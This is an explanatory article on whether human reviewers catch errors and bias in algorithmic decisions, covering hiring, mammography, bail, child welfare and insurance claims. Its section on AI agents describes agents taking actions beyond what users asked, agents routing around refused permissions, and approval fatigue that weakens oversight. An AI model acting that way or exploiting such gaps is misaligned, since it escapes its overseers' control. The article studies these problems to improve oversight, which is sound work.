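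Random sampling can reveal poor calibration. The employer could have recruiters read a random 200 of the 8,500 applications that the rule passes over. If the tool is wrong in 4% of them, the sample should contain about eight errors. But if the recruiters are also wrong in 6% of cases, independently of the tool, they will disagree with it about 19 times, and the tool will be right in 11 or 12 of those. A more experienced colleague therefore has to settle the disagreements before the employer can draw conclusions about the tool. If she finds 20 tool errors instead of eight, the tool's estimates of *q* are too low.

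The reviewer's error rate also varies. Applications that software misjudges, such as those from people with unusual careers or unfamiliar qualifications, are often hard for recruiters too. If recruiters are wrong in 18% of these hard cases, the threshold for those cases rises from 0.10 to 0.22, and most of the 1,500 reviews might no longer be worthwhile. The number of cases also affects the quality of review. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a reviewer who receives five requests a day with one who receives 500 and by the three-hundredth is tired and used to clicking "approve". An organisation that lowers its threshold to be safe sends its reviewers more cases, and may make each review worse.

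Finally, *h* depends on whether the reviewer sees the score. Suppose recruiters who see it accept the recommendation in a share *a* of cases and judge the rest independently, with the usual 6% error rate. The employer pays for every review but gets an independent judgment in only a share 1 − *a* of them, so the threshold becomes 0.06 + *r*/((1 − *a*)*c*). That is 0.14 if recruiters defer in half the cases and 0.22 if they defer in three-quarters.

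### A tested design: one radiologist or two

A large trial in Swedish breast cancer screening suggests that showing reviewers the score can also help. Normally, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the trial's AI group, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each examination scored 1 to 9, and two read each one scored 10. The radiologists saw the scores, and the software also marked suspicious areas in examinations scored 8 or higher.

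*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, reports interim results for about 80,000 women. Radiologists made 46,345 readings in the AI group, 44.3% fewer than the 83,231 in the control group. They found 244 cancers with AI and 203 without. The AI score directed their attention well, since 208 of the 244 cancers were among the 2,875 women with a score of 10.

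*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *The Lancet*, January 2026) reports the full results for about 106,000 women. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the control group. The rest were *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years. Radiologists correctly cleared 98.5% of the women without cancer in both groups, so the higher detection rate did not come with more false alarms.

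The trial's main measure was interval cancers, because they show what screening missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or 12% fewer with AI. The difference was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial was designed to establish that the AI group did not have over 20% more interval cancers, and it succeeded.

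ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reports that screening detected 338 of 420 cancers with AI and 262 of 355 without. Most of the difference in detection rates comes from the 76 additional cancers found at screening, as there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the additional cancers might never have harmed the women. Lång and colleagues raised this concern about *in situ* cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue, after radiologists found 60 of them with AI and 38 without. But the detection rate was also higher for invasive cancers, so in situ cancers cannot account for all of the increase.

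The researchers showed radiologists the scores because they expected that knowing how rare cancer is at low scores would prevent false alarms, and that a high score would make radiologists look harder. The false positive rate was the same in both groups at the interim stage, which suggests that the scores did not make radiologists overcautious. But Lång and colleagues warned that people could come to rely too much on the AI once studies had shown it to be safe.

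The trial also had a form of whole-system supervision. The researchers planned a safety analysis after 80,000 women had enrolled, and could halt the trial if radiologists in the AI group found only three cancers per 1,000 women instead of the usual five. The radiologists found 6.1 per 1,000, so the trial continued.

Radiologists read 30,464 examinations with scores of 1 to 7 and found six cancers in them. Leaving those examinations to the software would have removed about two-thirds of the remaining readings, but could have missed up to six of the 244 cancers. The trial did not test this approach. The results may also differ elsewhere, since 16 mostly experienced radiologists at one unit did all the reading, with one AI product.

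An employer would find it hard to run such a trial. A missed cancer usually becomes known eventually, so researchers can measure how often the software and the radiologists were wrong. An employer rarely learns how well a rejected applicant would have done the job, so it can estimate *q* and *h* only by having other people judge the same applications.

### When the software takes many actions

An AI *agent* carries out a task through a series of actions, such as opening files, running code and sending messages. If an employer asks an agent to invite the best 500 applicants and reject the others, it might take thousands of actions, and the emails it sends can't be unsent. A person can approve every action, only the plan at the start, or only actions listed as risky, such as sending messages.

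Approving a plan takes the least time, but a plan leaves out details. The employer might approve a plan to reject everyone below the cut-off, and the agent might then use last year's cut-off. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) makes this point about high-level plans, and adds that a person who is asked only after an irreversible action has been notified but has no control. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025), citing He and colleagues, reports that involving users in planning does not consistently improve the plans, because some users accept confident but wrong suggestions or add errors. It also reports that users are more effective at catching specific errors while the agent works.

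That advantage may disappear when there are many requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approve 97% of requests for single actions but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. Most of the single actions are probably harmless, so the 97% approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

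An experiment with 1,053 paid testers gives stronger evidence. The experimenters replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. They caught six commands that the automated check missed, so combining the two would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

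Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the automated check the default for many customers, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than real users. These objections are unlikely to explain all of such a large gap. Even so, Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

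People did better in Yan's experiment, in which 113 participants without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who reviewed every action blocked 60% of these seven. A second group reviewed only the actions that an automated check sent to them, and blocked 54%. The check sent them all seven, so any that went ahead had been approved by a participant.

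A third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. This is approval of listed risky actions, in which the user writes the list. The rules reduced approval requests from 18 to about 11, but the group blocked only 40% of the unrequested actions. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Some of these approvals may have reflected real preferences, since nearly everyone let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight. Yan also assigned some later recruits only to this group, which makes the comparison less reliable.

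Yan's participants may have done so much better than Anthropic's testers partly because Yan described each action in plain language, with the amount or recipient, while programmers often have to judge a line of code. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had turned approval off, and in 31 the request had not made clear what the command would do. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that requests should show whether an action can be undone.

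As they gain experience with an AI agent, many users seem to check less beforehand and step in more while it works. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code let it work without any approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% for users after 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. This kind of oversight suits programming, where people can usually reverse a mistake, better than it suits sending rejections.

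Asking only about irreversible actions would greatly reduce the number of requests. Anthropic used its own model to classify nearly a million actions by agents and estimated that 0.8% were irreversible. At that rate, a person would review eight actions in a thousand and might read them carefully. But the list of actions that need approval has to cover results as well as tools. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents look for another route when a user refuses permission. If the employer blocks only email, its agent could still reject the engineer through the applicant website.

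## Do human reviewers catch errors and unfair recommendations?

Human reviewers catch some errors and unfair recommendations, but not reliably, and they sometimes make good recommendations worse. In one experiment, online participants copied a biased hiring tool's recommendations almost exactly. But child-welfare workers in Pennsylvania were less likely to follow risk scores that a software fault had distorted.

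### Following too much, too little or selectively

Automation bias takes two forms. A reviewer may follow a wrong output, such as a recruiter who accepts the tool's rejection of the engineer even though her diploma is in the file. A reviewer may also miss a problem because the software didn't flag it. If the tool recommends an applicant whose professional licence has expired, the recruiter may never check the date. The studies below mostly test the first form.

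The opposite mistake is *algorithm aversion*, which means ignoring advice that is better than one's own judgment. Reviewers can also show *selective adherence*, following advice only when it fits what they already believe, including stereotypes.

These habits have different effects on fairness. The employer's tool recommends 30% of men and 21% of women, an impact ratio of 0.70. Suppose the recruiters follow it in half the cases and select 25.5% of both men and women in the other half. Overall, they select 27.75% of men and 23.25% of women, which raises the ratio to 0.84 and reduces the gap from 450 people to 225. But if they accept every man the tool recommends and reject one in ten of the women it recommends, their overrides make the result less fair, lowering the ratio to 0.63.

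Seeing an AI's advice before judging a case can distort a reviewer's judgment. In two experiments, *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* compared people who judged legal cases before seeing an AI assessment with people who saw it first. When the assessment was wrong, the people who judged first came closer to what the testimonies indicated. When it was right, seeing it first appeared to help in the first experiment, but the difference was not significant in the larger second experiment.

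### Two hiring experiments with biased advice

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested whether professionals would correct a discriminatory tool. The researchers asked several hundred members of the public to add up numbers for five minutes and to play a game in which they could repay borrowed money. They then asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose one person from each of 12 pairs of these people, as if hiring or lending. The professionals earned more if the person they chose had done more sums or repaid more.

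About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third got advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality. The rest got advice from a "generic" model that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told those with a model which kind it was, and warned the group with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory model as the fair one, despite the warning. They didn't follow either very closely. Even when the model graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the advice. This advantage may be inflated, because the researchers had trained the models on the same pool of applicants.

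The advice had a weak influence, but it still changed who was successful. Without advice, the professionals somewhat favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair model and turned into discrimination against women with the generic model. The generic model also led to discrimination against Italians, and the fair model did not reduce bias by nationality. The professionals' stated preferences carried about the same weight in all three groups, so the advice shifted their choices without strengthening their personal biases.

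In *No Thoughts Just AI*, a University of Washington experiment by Wilson, Sim and colleagues, participants copied AI recommendations much more closely. The researchers recruited 575 people in the United States through an online research platform, and 528 provided usable data. In each of four scenarios, a participant had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three candidates. Two candidates were white men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men. These four were equally qualified, and the fifth candidate was unqualified. Anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate therefore had to pick more people from one group than from the other.

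The first scenario had no AI recommendations. In the others, simulated AI recommendations were neutral, moderately biased (at rates the researchers had measured in real language models) or so biased that they included every candidate from one group and none from the other. The table shows the results for high-status jobs, such as construction manager.

| Advice | How often the software favoured white candidates | How often participants did |
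|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants who rated the recommendations as poor or unimportant were still influenced by them in some conditions.

The four main candidates were equally good, so the software's advice worked as a tie-breaker and each choice was defensible in itself. These figures therefore don't show that people will accept an obviously bad candidate because software recommends him. Each participant also saw only one moderately biased and one severely biased scenario, too few to notice a pattern. The employer's recruiters are in a similar position, since they can't see the gap between men and women in a day's files.

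The participants may also have been less careful than working recruiters. In 345 of 2,300 scenarios, they picked the unqualified candidate, whom the software never recommended. Wilson and colleagues excluded those scenarios from the analysis.

### Recruiters at a Danish job portal

Evidence from real recruitment is more favourable to human review. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) studied 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, from April 2023 to July 2025. Jobindex's recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs and contact suitable people. Software first shows them a list of 100 recommended candidates, which they can use or skip.

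The researchers divided the rate at which available women were selected by the rate for available men. A ratio of 1 means equal rates.

| Who chose the candidates | Ratio of women's rate to men's |
|---|---|
| Software alone (its top recommendations) | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who skipped the list | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who used the list and then searched | 0.85 |

For the vacancies where recruiters used the list, the software's top recommendations had a ratio of 0.71. The people recruiters contacted from the list had a ratio of 0.79, and those they found afterwards through their own searches had a ratio of 0.88. The recruiters therefore improved on the software's recommendations when they chose from the list, and improved the result further by searching beyond it.

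The recruiters did this without seeing candidates' names, photos or recorded gender, which Jobindex hides. They may have valued experience that the software underrated, or guessed gender from other details. Kaya and Bogers suggest that the recruiters may have been aiming for a more diverse shortlist, consciously or not.

The comparison between using and skipping the list is weaker, because recruiters chose when to use it, partly based on the industry and how hard the vacancy was to fill. The ratios also compare the selected candidates with everyone in the database, including people unqualified for the job, so a more equal ratio doesn't prove that recruiters chose better candidates. Jobindex doesn't know who was hired. One of the two researchers works for Jobindex.

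### Judges and risk scores

American courts have produced some of the best field evidence, because judges in many places see a risk score before deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. The early experiments used members of the public instead. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of this research, describes an influential 2019 experiment by Ben Green and Yiling Chen. Participants who saw an algorithm's recommendation predicted defendants' behaviour more accurately than those who didn't, but less accurately than the algorithm alone. The advice also affected Black and white high-risk defendants differently. In another 2019 experiment, participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing the advice.

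The first randomised field trial took place in Dane County, Wisconsin. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed interim data on 1,891 cases. In a random half of them, the judge received scores from the Public Safety Assessment, a tool based on age and criminal history. The judge also received a recommendation either to require cash bail or to release the person on a signed promise to return.

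Judges' mistakes are hard to measure because nobody can observe what a defendant required to pay bail would have done if released without it. Randomly assigning cases to be decided with or without the scores makes it possible to compare the number of mistakes in the two groups, even though the total in each remains unknown. Suppose each group has 1,000 defendants. Without scores, judges release 740 of them without bail, of whom 595 behave and 145 offend. With scores, they release 750, of whom 600 behave and 150 offend. The scores have led to five more mistaken releases. But because the groups were assigned randomly, they contain about the same number of people who would behave if released. Judges with scores released five more of these people, so they mistakenly required bail from about five fewer. The total number of mistakes is therefore about the same in both groups.

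The real trial found no significant change in the judges' accuracy, either overall or for white and non-white defendants separately. Judges agreed with the tool in about 70% of cases without seeing its recommendation and about 76% after seeing it. The tool recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while judges required it in only about 25%. The tool was overly strict, and judges protected some defendants by departing from its advice. If they had always followed it, more people would have paid bail unnecessarily, and there would have been significantly more errors overall in predicting violent offences.

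*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied judges in a large mid-Atlantic city where the court assigned cases almost at random. It compared each judge with an algorithm that would release the same share of defendants. 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm would have when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than chance. On average, overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness.

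The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because a tool can be better than most judges at telling risky defendants from safe ones and still recommend too much detention. In Wisconsin the tool did worse partly because it recommended bail so often, and how often it does that depends on where officials set the threshold. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate constant, so they compared only how well the tool and the judges told the two groups apart.

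Reviewers who depart from a tool's advice can also widen racial gaps. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review research showing that Virginia judges who departed from a sentencing tool's recommendations tended to give Black defendants longer sentences. They suggest that bias against people outside the judges' own group may be a reason, though the correlation doesn't prove it.

Kentucky judges could already see risk scores when they began receiving recommendations for cases below a cut-off in June 2011 (Plausibly Exogenous, *Algorithmic Help*, 2023). Albright (2023) found that recommendations of leniency widened the gap between Black and white defendants with identical scores, because some judges followed them more than others. Such a gap can arise even when no judge treats the two groups differently, if the judges who most often follow the lenient advice hear more cases with white defendants.

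Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have had at most modest effects on judges' decisions and find no sign of widespread over-reliance. In Virginia, the influence of the recommendations declined over time. The main question for judges is therefore whether they override the recommendations in the right cases.

### Child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County

Some reviewers do override recommendations in the right cases. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. Since 2016, software has shown them a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from public records. A technical fault later made some scores wrong. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova reported in 2020 that workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even where they needed a supervisor's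 approval to override it.

A 2022 study by Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and colleagues examined four years of decisions in the same county. If the county had followed the algorithm alone, the gap between the shares of Black and white children it investigated would have been 20%. The workers' decisions reduced it to 9%. In interviews, workers said they looked at the whole situation and adjusted for what the software couldn't take into account. The study's results were less clear on whether the workers' decisions were also more accurate.

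### Does required oversight excuse bad systems?

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 such policies and argues that they depend on reviewers to recognise bad recommendations, which the evidence suggests most people can't do reliably. In Green's view, the promise of review makes it easier for agencies to adopt systems too flawed to run alone. He proposes that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that people can oversee it.

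*Better together* notes that the EU's Court of Justice has linked human intervention with fairness, including in the SCHUFA case. The Joint Research Centre experiment casts doubt on that link, because professionals who knew that a model discriminated followed its recommendations as much as those of a fair model.

Green's proposal depends only on the claim that some reviewers fail and that an organisation can't know in advance whether its own will. The mid-Atlantic study strongly supports this, since judges using the same tool in the same court ranged from better than the algorithm to worse than chance. The evidence doesn't support the stronger claim that people are generally incapable of oversight. The recruiters in Denmark and the hotline workers in Pennsylvania improved on their software's recommendations, at least in how equally they treated groups, and judges in Wisconsin made better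 decisions than the tool would have made alone.

Part of Green's argument is that oversight rules make flawed systems seem acceptable. Accuracy experiments can't establish whether this is true. The Dutch benefits scandal fits the claim, because employees checked every high-risk application while the model continued to use nationality. But the case doesn't show that the office would have rejected the model without reviewers.

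In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Elish compares human operators to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. When an automated system fails, the nearest person may take the blame despite having had little control over it. Blaming that person protects the system and the organisation behind it. A recruiter who spent 12 minutes on the engineer's file could be blamed for the rejection, although the provider built the tool and a manager set the cut-off.

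None of the experiments measured blame, but one study shows how fear of it might affect reviewers. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that just before an election, judges seeking another term became much more likely to follow an algorithm's advice to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon after the vote. The rate of pretrial misconduct hardly changed, so following the advice more often did not make their decisions noticeably better. The judges may have been protecting themselves, since voters can punish a judge who releases someone against advice.

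In follow-up interviews, Gaudeul and colleagues found that the hiring and banking professionals put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. The participants also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI's recommendations. If an employer doesn't provide that guidance, its recruiters are responsible for the decision without a standard for making it.

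### Why do some reviewers help and others harm?

The studies differ in several ways, so they can't show which difference explains their results. The clearest difference is whether reviewers had useful information that the software lacked. In the Joint Research Centre experiment, the professionals saw the same facts about applicants that the generic model used, so they had little to add beyond their own views on fairness. Hotline workers in Allegheny County could consider what the caller had told them. In Denmark, recruiters could search the whole database for people missing from the list.

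Extra information helps only if the reviewer can tell what is relevant. All the judges in the mid-Atlantic city knew things about defendants that the algorithm did not, but most used them badly. The less accurate judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicted little. They also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing the case of someone else who had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. When Angelova and colleagues surveyed the judges, the less accurate ones attached far more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the more accurate ones paid more attention to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources.

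Expertise protects less than one might expect. The more and less accurate judges had similar years of experience, although the more accurate ones were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. Kaya and Bogers also describe an earlier experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters did worse than inexperienced ones when using high-quality AI. Dell'Acqua called this "falling asleep at the wheel" because people may make less effort when they have better software.

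Higher stakes don't reliably help reviewers either. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre study lost money by ignoring good advice, and the elections changed judges' behaviour but had little effect on misconduct.

Quick feedback may improve people's accuracy. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* reports an experiment in which 400 online participants predicted whether defendants would reoffend and learned immediately whether each answer was right. Their average accuracy was 62%, close to the 65% of COMPAS, a commercial risk score. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report considerably poorer results in studies without such feedback, which the employer's recruiters rarely get.

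Practice with the software may not teach reviewers to disregard its poor recommendations. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, in The Parliament Magazine, describes an experiment in which people did not learn to do so over several rounds, even with an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

The time reviewers spend may matter too. Participants in the Washington experiment had less than a minute per résumé, which the researchers chose to resemble real screening. Among Jobindex recruiters who used the list, the ratio between women and men was 0.73 for CV summaries viewed, 0.78 for CVs opened and 0.85 for people contacted. Kaya and Bogers attribute this increase to closer attention at each stage. But they didn't vary how long recruiters spent on a CV, so the increase may instead be due to better information in the full CVs.

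## What makes human review more than a formality?

Human review is more than a formality when the reviewer can find the system's mistakes and is free to correct them. Six conditions should help: enough time, authority to override the system without penalty, information beyond the score, a judgement recorded before the score appears, written reasons, and feedback on outcomes. Researchers have directly tested having reviewers record their judgement first. The evidence on information and feedback is weaker, and the case for time, authority and written reasons rests mostly on argument and examples of failed review.

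### Denials at 1.2 seconds per claim

In many US states, a company doctor has to review a claim before a health insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported from internal Cigna documents that the insurer's doctors had denied over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

Cigna's PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis") process uses software to check whether a patient's diagnosis is one for which the company considers the test or treatment necessary. If it isn't, the claim goes to a doctor for denial. Former employees said doctors signed these denials in batches without opening patients' files, and one described submitting 50 in ten seconds. At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours, compared with 5,000 hours at one minute each.

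According to former executives, an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, about as much as many of the tests. A proper review could therefore cost more than it saved. In that case, an insurer can pay such claims unread, as Cigna had done for one nerve test, or deny them quickly and wait for appeals. Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, appealed after Cigna refused to cover his $350 vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An independent reviewer then read his file and found the test justified, seven months after he had taken it.

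Cigna disputes this account. Cigna (2023) replied that PxDx is simple software that matches codes to speed up payments to doctors, and that it does not use AI or an algorithm. In a longer statement, Cigna said that it used the process for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures and automatically paid 94% of the claims. The patients had already received their treatment, and their doctors could resubmit a claim with a corrected code. In a court filing, the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and said that its doctors considered the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial.

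The 94% figure covers claims that the software approved, so it doesn't measure how carefully doctors read the rest. Cigna argues more convincingly that a fixed rule about codes leaves a doctor little to decide. But if so, the doctor's signature gives patients little protection, and van Terheyden's case depended on information in his file.

Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023. Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025) reported that a federal judge had dismissed their claim for the denied benefits but let other claims proceed. The surviving claims are that Cigna breached its duty to act in its members' interests and broke a California law under which only licensed physicians may decide what is medically necessary. In August 2026 the two sides were still questioning witnesses. Their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines*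 (2026) proposed a deadline of 29 October 2026 for the patients to ask for permission to sue on behalf of everyone affected, with arguments on that request continuing until March 2027. An earlier order had set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar class action is under way in Connecticut.

### Time and the freedom to disagree

Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, but the hiring studies don't establish how much time is enough. An employer can at least find a minimum by timing an experienced recruiter who checks every document. If she never needs less than six minutes, a colleague who finishes in 40 seconds has skipped something. A log of review times can therefore show that a review was a formality, but it can't prove that a longer one was careful.

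Reviewers may also be punished for using their formal power to disagree. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her…* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes the experience of Debby Day, who had reviewed cases at Cigna for nearly 15 years. Day said she kept finding errors in files nurses had prepared, such as the wrong body part or disease. In one case, a nurse had listed a mother as the patient instead of her newborn, who needed an epilepsy evaluation. Day's correction prevented an almost certain denial. By her account, managers responded by putting her on a performance improvement plan and telling her to work faster.

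The files in Day's story came from nurses, not software, but someone reviewing a tool's recommendations would face the same pressure. Cigna says its doctors have no incentive to deny claims, but Day said, "Deny, deny, deny. That's how you hit your numbers." A speed target rewards whichever decision takes less time, and following a recommendation is usually quicker than departing from it.

Smaller obstacles may matter less. The hotline workers in Allegheny County departed from faulty risk scores even when they needed a supervisor's approval. Neither case includes a comparison between reviewers who face a penalty and similar reviewers who don't, so the size of the penalty's effect is unknown.

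### Judging before the score appears

The evidence is better for having reviewers record their own judgement before they see the AI's. In the two experiments with legal cases, people who did so were less misled by wrong AI assessments. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) also cites a 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues on "cognitive forcing", which means designing the screen so that people have to think before they accept advice. In one design, people were asked to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion. Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance, but participants liked the most effective designs least.

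Reviewers who judge before seeing the score have to examine every case in full. They can't do as the Swedish radiologists did and use the score to decide where to look harder. The employer could compromise by hiding the score in a random tenth of its 1,500 reviews until the recruiter has recorded a decision.

Those 150 cases would also show how strongly the score influences recruiters. In the Wisconsin trial, seeing the tool's recommendation raised judges' agreement with it by only about six percentage points. If the employer's recruiters agreed with the tool 72% of the time when the score was hidden and 97% of the time when they could see it, the score would change the outcome in about a quarter of reviews.

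### Reasons and feedback

Many organisations require a written reason only when a reviewer overrides the system, which makes agreeing easier. If a reason takes two minutes to write, a recruiter with 30 files a day can save up to an hour a day by never disagreeing. Requiring a reason for every decision removes that advantage, but recruiters may soon paste the same sentence into each file. A better form requires a fact that the recruiter can find only in the application, such as the applicant's highest qualification. The employer can then check the answers against the applications.

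Some experimental evidence suggests that feedback helps. People who learned at once whether their predictions about defendants were right did better than people in other studies without feedback, though those studies differed in other ways too. Feedback can also make people trust an algorithm too little. Wang and Baiocchi cite research in which an algorithm's early mistakes made people distrust it later, even when it was right. An employer that can't find out how rejected applicants would have done can still tell recruiters the results of appeals, or have a second recruiter judge some files independently, though the second recruiter may also be wrong.

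### More information, or just an explanation?

The reviewers who improved on their software in Denmark and Allegheny County could consult information other than its score. An explanation of the score tells the reviewer about the software but nothing new about the person. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier experiments on explanations. In one, explanations could make joint decisions less accurate. In the other, people accepted the AI's advice more readily when it came with an explanation, but were no more accurate.

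Daish and colleagues tested another kind of explanation, a chart of the AI's racial bias. They recruited 48 ordinary Americans online, with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. Each participant decided whether to grant parole to a series of people under three conditions, in an order that varied between participants: alone, with AI advice, and with both AI advice and the chart.

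The profiles came from real criminal records in Florida, with a photograph added from another source. The researchers copied each criminal history across race and sex, so neither was linked to reoffending. They also simulated the AI, making its advice right exactly half the time. They used a random number generator to produce the charts, half of which indicated high bias and half low bias.

| | Alone | With AI advice | With advice and bias chart |
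|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per participant | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 59% | 60% |
| Average share of denials that were correct | 45% | 53% | 63% |
| Average gap between Black and white denial rates (points) | 27 | 19 | 14 |
| The same gap if participants had tossed a coin (points) | 27 | 20 | 14 |
| Usability score out of 100 | 76 | 73 | 65 |

Daish and colleagues measured ten gaps of this kind between racial groups or between the sexes. Seven differed significantly across the three conditions, and all seven were smallest when participants saw the chart. The researchers concluded that the chart made decisions fairer.

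The coin-toss row casts serious doubt on that conclusion. Daish and colleagues counted the size of each participant's gap and ignored its direction, so chance differences could not cancel out. One extra denial created a gap of 25 points when a participant worked alone and saw four Black and four white candidates, but only about six points with the chart, where there were 16 of each. Random decisions would therefore appear fairer in the condition with more cases. The researchers ran a simulation beforehand and found no significant effect from the different numbers of decisions, but coin tosses produce almost the same racial gaps as they reported.

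The increase in correct denials may have a similar cause. Half the candidates had reoffended, so a group that is 60% accurate must be right in more than half of its denials. The average can be 45% only because it weights each participant's score equally, including the 0% of someone who denied parole once and was wrong. Such extreme scores are more common when people make only eight decisions.

The chart did not significantly reduce how often participants agreed with the AI (59% without it and 57% with it), but it made the system harder to use. Participants correctly identified the amount of bias 65% of the time and its direction 60%. Because the advice and the charts contained no useful information, the experiment can't show whether a chart of real bias would help a parole official. A clearer test would give everyone the same number of cases in each condition.

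### Why the override rate misleads

Organisations often judge review by the *override rate*, the share of recommendations that reviewers reject. This rate is easy to obtain but hard to interpret without knowing how many recommendations were wrong. Suppose recruiters review 1,000 recommendations and override 20, a rate of 2%. If 100 of the recommendations were wrong, the recruiters missed at least 80 errors. If only 20 were wrong, they may have caught them all.

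The override rate divided by the tool's error rate gives the largest share of errors that reviewers could have caught. It does not show how many they did catch. Two recruiters can have the same override rate and opposite effects:

| | Wrong recommendations overridden (of 100) | Right recommendations overridden (of 900) | Override rate | Wrong decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiter A | 50 | 10 | 6% | 60 |
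| Recruiter B | 10 | 50 | 6% | 140 |

Without review there would be 100 wrong decisions, so recruiter B makes the results worse. A manager who sees only the override rate can't tell the two recruiters apart, and a target for overrides would encourage A to behave more like B. The employer needs to know how often recruiters override wrong recommendations and how often they override right ones, and to measure this it needs cases where it already knows the answer.

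### Planting errors to test reviewers

A *seeded error* is a recommendation that the organisation knows to be wrong and places among real cases to see whether reviewers notice. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands worked this way. The employer might plant 100 files in which the tool appears to have misread a diploma. If recruiters catch 62, the estimated catch rate is 62%, but another 100 files would probably give a slightly different result. The usual margin of error for a share *p* of *n* cases is:

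1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

With *p* = 0.62 and *n* = 100, the margin of error is about 0.10, which gives a 95% interval of about 52% to 72%. The recruiters almost certainly miss more than a quarter of such errors and might miss nearly half.

The test is much less useful for judging individuals. If four recruiters each receive 25 of the files, the margin of error for each is about 19 points, so one who catches 62% could have a true catch rate between 43% and 81%. Halving the margin takes four times as many files. The estimates hold only if the planted errors resemble real ones. Recruiters who catch 62% of misread diplomas may catch far fewer subtle mistakes, such as a tool undervaluing experience gained abroad. Some of the test files should contain correct recommendations, because a recruiter who rejects all the tool's advice would otherwise get a perfect score.

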